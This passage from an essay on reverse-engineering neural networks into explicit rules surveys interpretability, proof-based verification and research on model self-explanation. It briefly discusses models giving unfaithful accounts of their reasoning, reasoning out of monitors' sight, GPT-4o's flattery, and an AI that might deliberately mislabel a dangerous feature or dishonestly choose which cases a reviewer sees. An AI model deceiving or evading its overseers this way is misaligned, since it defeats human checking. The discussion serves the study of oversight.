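In all of these studies, people had to devise the proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how software could in principle construct such a proof from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activity of many layers. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. They could prove useful guarantees about single MLP layers, but not about the whole model, because the errors were too large.

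Some of the error arose because several features affected the same unit at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the features' combined effect on a unit. When the researchers penalised this overlap in training, the strongest feature's share rose to 60 per cent, and the reconstruction was almost as accurate. So at least part of the difficulty comes from how people train crosscoders, and changing the training can reduce it.

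For language models, researchers also have to worry about small changes of wording. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. With an autoencoder for GPT-2, changing one word could leave only about 11 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence could leave about 5. With an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, about 18 remained after a one-word change and 14 after a full rephrasing. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence were about cultivating a pathogen, but after a small change of wording they were about workplace culture. A safety inspector who read only the features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

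Part of this comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of the single-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the model's real activity for a whole range of synonyms. By training an autoencoder with these limits in mind, they cut the largest possible error in one layer by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay the same.

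Their software cannot yet follow a range of inputs through an entire language model, so it checks each layer separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers comparable guarantees for attention, but again only for inputs close to one researchers have already studied.

### Replacing the network with proven code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose discarding a neural network once it has learned its skill. They argue that neural networks are exceptionally good at learning but have no special advantage at running what they have learned. An AI system would therefore extract the network's knowledge and methods and rewrite them as ordinary code, along with a proof that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. People would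 decide on the specification, with help from AI, and no AI system would be allowed to write the program that checks the proofs.

The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that a proof checker for a system called Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, which a person could read in an afternoon. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, because even a very clever AI system can't get a false theorem past a correct checker.

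Michaud's binary adder is a small example of most of this process, but nobody can yet do the extraction for a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and were relying on AI to automate interpretability research.

They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is true of a machine with a finite number of states, but the shortest proof might amount to trying every input.

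A broader programme, guaranteed safe AI, aims to verify a system's behaviour without requiring anyone to extract its skill. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the programme by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the risk. The system can remain unreadable as long as the verifier can check its proposed actions. Engineers already use similar checks for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions.

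It is much harder to write a world model for a system that deals with people or the economy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that it has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and that the verifier has proved a plan safe for $n$ steps. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

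If the chance of error is one in a million per step, a plan of 1,000 steps is at least 99.9 per cent safe. If the chance is one in a thousand, the guarantee drops to 37 per cent. The approach can therefore tolerate only a small chance of error per step when the plan is long.

Their other reply is that an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so good enough world models must be possible. But people may still be unable to write such a system's knowledge down in a form they can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing what a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. That removes the need to predict people, though it may also rule out many useful plans.

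Some critics think such proofs will never be possible for advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a fairly minor worry, since current theories are extremely accurate in everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the more serious difficulty that an AI system couldn't work out from perfect physics alone whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

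The specification can be as hard to write as the world model. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as not hitting anything, are at level 3.

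A specification is itself a set of explicit rules, so the people who write one may have the same trouble as knowledge engineers. But a specification is sometimes easier to state than the skill. A surgeon who can't explain how hard to push during a colonoscopy can still say that the bowel must not tear. To prove that a robot would never tear it, however, engineers would also need an accurate model of each patient's bowel.

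### Checking the product and leaving the skill unread

Dalrymple went on to run a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that could work with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that this no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce software and other designs together with proofs. Its leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall (a program that controls what can enter a computer network) with a proof that it works as specified.

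Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, argues that people cannot check software as fast as AI now writes it. In *Safeguarded AI*, she cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

A person can check such a product without understanding the skill that produced it. To check a sorted list, for example, they only have to confirm that each item is at least as large as the one before it and that nothing has been added or lost. The check is the same whether a three-line program or a large neural network did the sorting.

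This already works for advanced mathematics. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reported that the proofs in Anthropic's lattice results had passed a check in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. An internal Claude model had found the results. In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. According to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

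An algorithm is a set of explicit rules that any competent programmer can follow. But when a model invents one, the skill of inventing it remains in the model's weights. The algorithm doesn't show how the model found it, so someone with a different problem would have to go back to the model. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still need to check that the statement is the one a cryptographer cares about.

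Checking the product is much less useful where there is no agreed test. It is easy to check whether a chess program has found checkmate in three moves, but hard to check whether a quiet move slightly improves its position. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions often disagreed, so there was no single right answer to compare the program with. The same is true of much of the work people most want experts for, such as deciding whether to operate or whom to hire.

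*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. One likely reason is that developers can use an automatic test to train a model as well as to check it. If so, models will be slower to learn the skills that people find hardest to check.

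A correct product is also weak evidence of how the model that made it will do on other tasks. A model could write a firewall that is proven to work and still give a patient bad advice.

### AI assistants that do the reading

If no person can read millions of rules, AI systems could read them instead. Language models already write many of the labels for autoencoder features. But someone has to check the labels, and a sample can miss rare errors. If people examine 1,000 of the 34 million labels at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all the labels are wrong, but that could still be about 100,000 labels. If the AI system had deliberately mislabelled a single dangerous feature, the sample would have one chance in 34,000 of including it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the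 risks of interpretability research.

People don't have to trust the assistant if its explanation is part of a proof. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program so that it never guarantees more accuracy than the network has, whatever explanation it receives. A mistaken or dishonest explanation from an AI system could at worst weaken the guarantee. The same applies to code that comes with a proof. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs to labels in ordinary language, but nobody can yet produce proofs that guarantee much about large models.

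Even with a perfect proof checker, people would have to decide whether the specification and the assumptions behind the proof are right. Ammann expects more and more to depend on these as AI takes over the rest of the work. Her programme is therefore looking for ways AI could help people write and review specifications, including when the knowledge they need is tacit. An assistant might show a doctor that the paracetamol rule permits two full doses either side of midnight, so that he can decide whether that is acceptable. This is close to Compton's method of having pathologists correct particular cases. But the doctor can correct only the cases he is shown, and if the assistant chooses them, it could leave out the ones that matter, either by mistake or dishonestly.

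## Does the human evidence carry over to learned models?

The easiest way to get a model's rules would be to ask for them, as knowledge engineers asked experts for theirs. Chatbots readily explain their answers, but their explanations have some of the same faults as people's.

### An explanation that doesn't match the calculation

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a final 5, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

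Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to find its own way to calculate them. If so, its explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson got from shoppers, because an outsider could have given the same one. The resemblance may be superficial, since a model trained on human explanations would probably sound like a person even if it worked quite differently.

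A user would have no reason to doubt Claude's explanation that it carried the 1, because that method does give 95. In Quine's terms, the method fits Claude's answer but did not guide it.

Claude's written working can also be unreliable. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step Claude wrote down, the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no trace of one. This is only weak evidence that Claude didn't do the calculation, because circuit tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes and may have missed it. When the researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there.

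Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the hardest maths problems that models solved without written working were at first ones that take a strong student about 6 minutes, and later ones that take about 40.

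A model may be able to report some of its internal activity more easily than the rest. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a language model can report some of the activity in its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare this activity to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain holds the information that people are conscious of. Ericsson and Simon similarly thought that people can report what is in short-term memory but not the automatic steps behind it.

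### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers usually can't tell whether a person's explanation is right, because they don't know what really caused the behaviour. With a model, they can often check the explanation by changing something and running the model again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of such experiments to train models to explain themselves.

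In one task, researchers ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on the words "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". This sometimes changed the model's answer from France to Italy. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict what would happen. In another task, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to predict whether the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

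| Model predicting Qwen's behaviour | Replaced activity | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that a hint would change its answer only 8.6 per cent of the time, but hints changed it in about half the cases. A fairly small amount of training greatly improved these self-reports, so their poor accuracy was not fixed.

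The comparison with Llama resembles Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether people's reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses, and Qwen passed it. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this kind of advantage follows from how networks are built. A copy of Qwen already represents things as Qwen does, but Llama first has to learn to translate Qwen's representations. Another of Li and colleagues' results supports this. When they trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. Being similar to the model under study seems to have helped about as much as being the same model.

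Whether this counts as introspection hardly matters to someone who wants rules. A more serious limitation is that the training examples came from outside the model, since Li and colleagues had to run interpretability experiments before they could teach a model to predict the results. The training then saves a lot of work, because Llama needed less than 1 per cent of the available examples to reach between 71 and 89 per cent of its eventual scores for describing its own features. But Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases people must still check such explanations by more rigorous methods.

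It is also unclear how far the training carries over to new questions. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that it worked for new positions in a text but not for units or layers missing from the training examples. More encouragingly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations kept up as its behaviour drifted, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour.

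Other tests of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Barez and colleagues add that models are no better at estimating the randomness setting of their own output than that of other models' output. They also cite evidence that some standard tests of whether a model can describe internal activity can be passed without access to that activity. They conclude that models can have special access to their own workings in some tasks, but not universally or reliably.

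*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a language model's decision and its report about that decision use the same internal computation. Such a test might give the model's explanations some of the assurance that MYCIN's had. In the addition example, researchers would check whether Claude's explanation drew on the two paths that produced 95. They wouldn't need to understand the explanation, but they would need access to the model's internals.

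### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers was wrong, but the researchers found a better one by examining its internal computations. An expert's inability to explain a skill is evidence about what self-reports leave out. Reverse-engineering relies instead on what other people can find out, and they can study a network far more thoroughly than they can study a surgeon.

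Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight, but nobody can read the strength of every connection in a living person's brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any part of it at any point in the calculation. A surgeon never performs exactly the same operation twice. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, but usually because the software picks words partly at random, which researchers can switch off.

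Models are also easy to copy, which helps with the old dispute about whether hard questioning reveals what people know or gives them the idea. Researchers can question one copy of a model and leave another alone, or restart the first copy as if the conversation had never happened. An interviewer who has questioned a student can't find out what that student would have said without the questions.

These advantages depend on having the weights. Companies usually choose to keep the weights of their most capable models private, so many outside researchers have to study smaller models or rely on what a company lets them see.

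Good access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move any atom at will, but might still not understand the weather. They think the field can succeed only if explanatory optimism is right and people can understand the methods that networks learn.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that researchers who study neural networks can repeat mistakes made in brain research. One mistake is to assume that a system uses all the information it contains. Neuroscientists can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Language models likewise store grammatical information that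 their task doesn't require.

Inferring what a part does from what happens when it stops working is also risky. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary problem. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the first experiment alone would be misleading. The same inference can fail in networks, because later parts may compensate for a missing one. But researchers can record how each later part of a network responds, then rerun the test with all of them held at their original values, which nobody can do with a finch's brain.

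### Whether complexity is the real obstacle

Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept all these advantages and still expect reverse-engineering to fail, because their main argument in AI Frontiers is about complexity rather than access. A complex system has a huge number of parts joined by many weak connections, and its behaviour depends more on how the parts work together than on any one of them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule of air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are also complex systems, and point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

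They also argue from the field's record. In a 2021 study, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one unit in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern. The pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team reported on how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. After months of work, the team found a group of units that seemed to be involved, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

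This argument is better than the one from human experts because it would still apply if every expert could explain their skill perfectly. But the two examples are mainly evidence against explanations in terms of single units or small groups of units, and a failure after months of work could be due to poor methods or to complexity.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. His point about closed, deterministic systems is a good one, because those properties let experiments repeat exactly. His point about design is weaker, because people design the architecture and the training but not the weights. Biology also offers only limited encouragement, since biologists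 understand a great deal about how a mouse works, but nobody has a complete set of rules for what it will do.

Potts accepts that current interpretability methods may not be good enough, and he can't name a case in which interpretability clearly made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, developers fixed it without identifying any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to become inadequate eventually.

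*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) rejects the charge that the field tries to explain everything in terms of the smallest parts. Life scientists describe mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and no single level is the correct one. A meteorologist who explains rain by a cold front pushing under warm air describes a mechanism without mentioning molecules. By the same reasoning, a network could have an understandable mechanism even if its individual units make no sense.

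Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to look inside models, but on a larger scale. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. So the disagreement is partly about how much detail to aim for. But large-scale descriptions usually leave out rare cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott say are often where the risks are. If they are right about complexity, their approach may help control models, but it won't produce a complete set of rules either.

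### Tacit knowledge inside a network

Hendrycks and Hiscott use Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to suggest that a model's skill may be impossible to spell out. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, also thinks that language models can have tacit knowledge, but she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition, which implies almost the opposite.

In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one structure inside it is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule describes. This requires more than behaviour that fits the rule, but the system need not store the rule and look it up, as MYCIN did. Budding gives the example of a network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin. The network might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might handle all sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one shared part, whether they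 begin "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".

Both networks would give the same answers, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. But changing the shared part in one would change all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, while changing a memorised sentence in the other would affect only that sentence. This partly answers Quine's question about how to tell which grammar a person has.

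Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

1. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
2. Inputs that are related in meaning must go through the same internal structure.
3. These inputs must have some property in common that leads the system to treat them alike.

He thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. In such a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the patterns for different mentions of coffee may have nothing in common to all of them. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to be identical. Language models turn words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this is enough for the models to process those words in similar ways.

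Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They located an MLP that seemed important for recalling a fact and edited its weights so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. We would expect this if a shared structure produced the answers.

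Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and others affected unrelated facts. Another team later found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer where the tracing method had located the fact. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can change a fact by editing that layer, but not that the model stores the fact only there.

If Budding is right, tacit knowledge in a model is encouraging for anyone who wants to write down its rules, because a short rule could describe a single structure that produces many answers. A model that had memorised every sentence separately would need a much longer description. Budding also distinguishes tacit knowledge that takes work to find from tacit knowledge that nobody could describe even in principle. The experiment on GPT-J is an example of the first kind. She adds that whether knowledge is of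 the second kind depends partly on the vocabulary available, since a structure with no everyday description may still have a technical one.

### Teaching grandmasters without stating a rule

People may also be able to learn something from a model before anyone has put it into words. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

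The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. For each pattern they kept, they chose positions in which it was especially strong.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of the positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, though nobody had given them a rule to apply.

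The study was small and compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles or from differences in difficulty. Still, the result is more encouraging than Roycroft's attempt to learn an ending from a table that didn't group the positions by idea. Schut and colleagues grouped them using AlphaZero's own activity.

The concepts were already explicit in one sense, because each was a list of numbers that a computer could use to score a position. The grandmasters gained some ability to use the ideas, but they did not gain a statement of them that anyone could check. They also had a lifetime of chess experience. A beginner who saw the same examples would probably learn very little, much as the medical students gained less than surgical trainees from surgeons' written steps. An illustrated album of rare chicks would similarly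 give learners well-chosen examples instead of a complete rule.

### Which steps of the inference survive

The inference from human experts to learned models had seven steps. They now look like this:

| Step | How it stands |
|---|---|
| 1. Skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do. | Well supported. Models often misdescribe their own workings too. |
| 2. Nobody can write down what they cannot say as complete, readable rules. | False as a general claim. |
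| 3. So some human skill cannot be turned fully into such rules. | Possibly true, but it needs a different argument. |
| 4. Models learn much as people do, and the largest are comparably complex. | Partly true, but it ignores the difference in access. |
| 5. So the skill of models cannot be turned fully into such rules either. | False for some small models and undecided for large ones. |
| 6. To reverse-engineer a model fully is to produce rules that pass all four tests. | Acceptable as a definition. |
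| 7. Therefore learned models cannot be fully reverse-engineered. | Does not follow. |

Step 2 is even less convincing for models than for people. Outsiders needed only film and geometry to work out the rule for catching a ball, while in the addition example researchers could trace the model's calculation itself.

Step 4 can extend a limit from people to models only if both share the cause of that limit. If a surgeon's rules are missing because neither he nor anyone else can observe his automatic steps, that gives no reason to expect the same problem with a network. But if they are missing because the skill consists largely of handling irregular cases, a network with the same skill may be just as hard to describe briefly.

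Sexing chicks and interpreting pathology results both seem to involve many irregular cases. A network that learned to do either job as well as the experts would presumably have to handle many of the same exceptions. Reading its weights might reveal how it does so, but the resulting list could still be very long.
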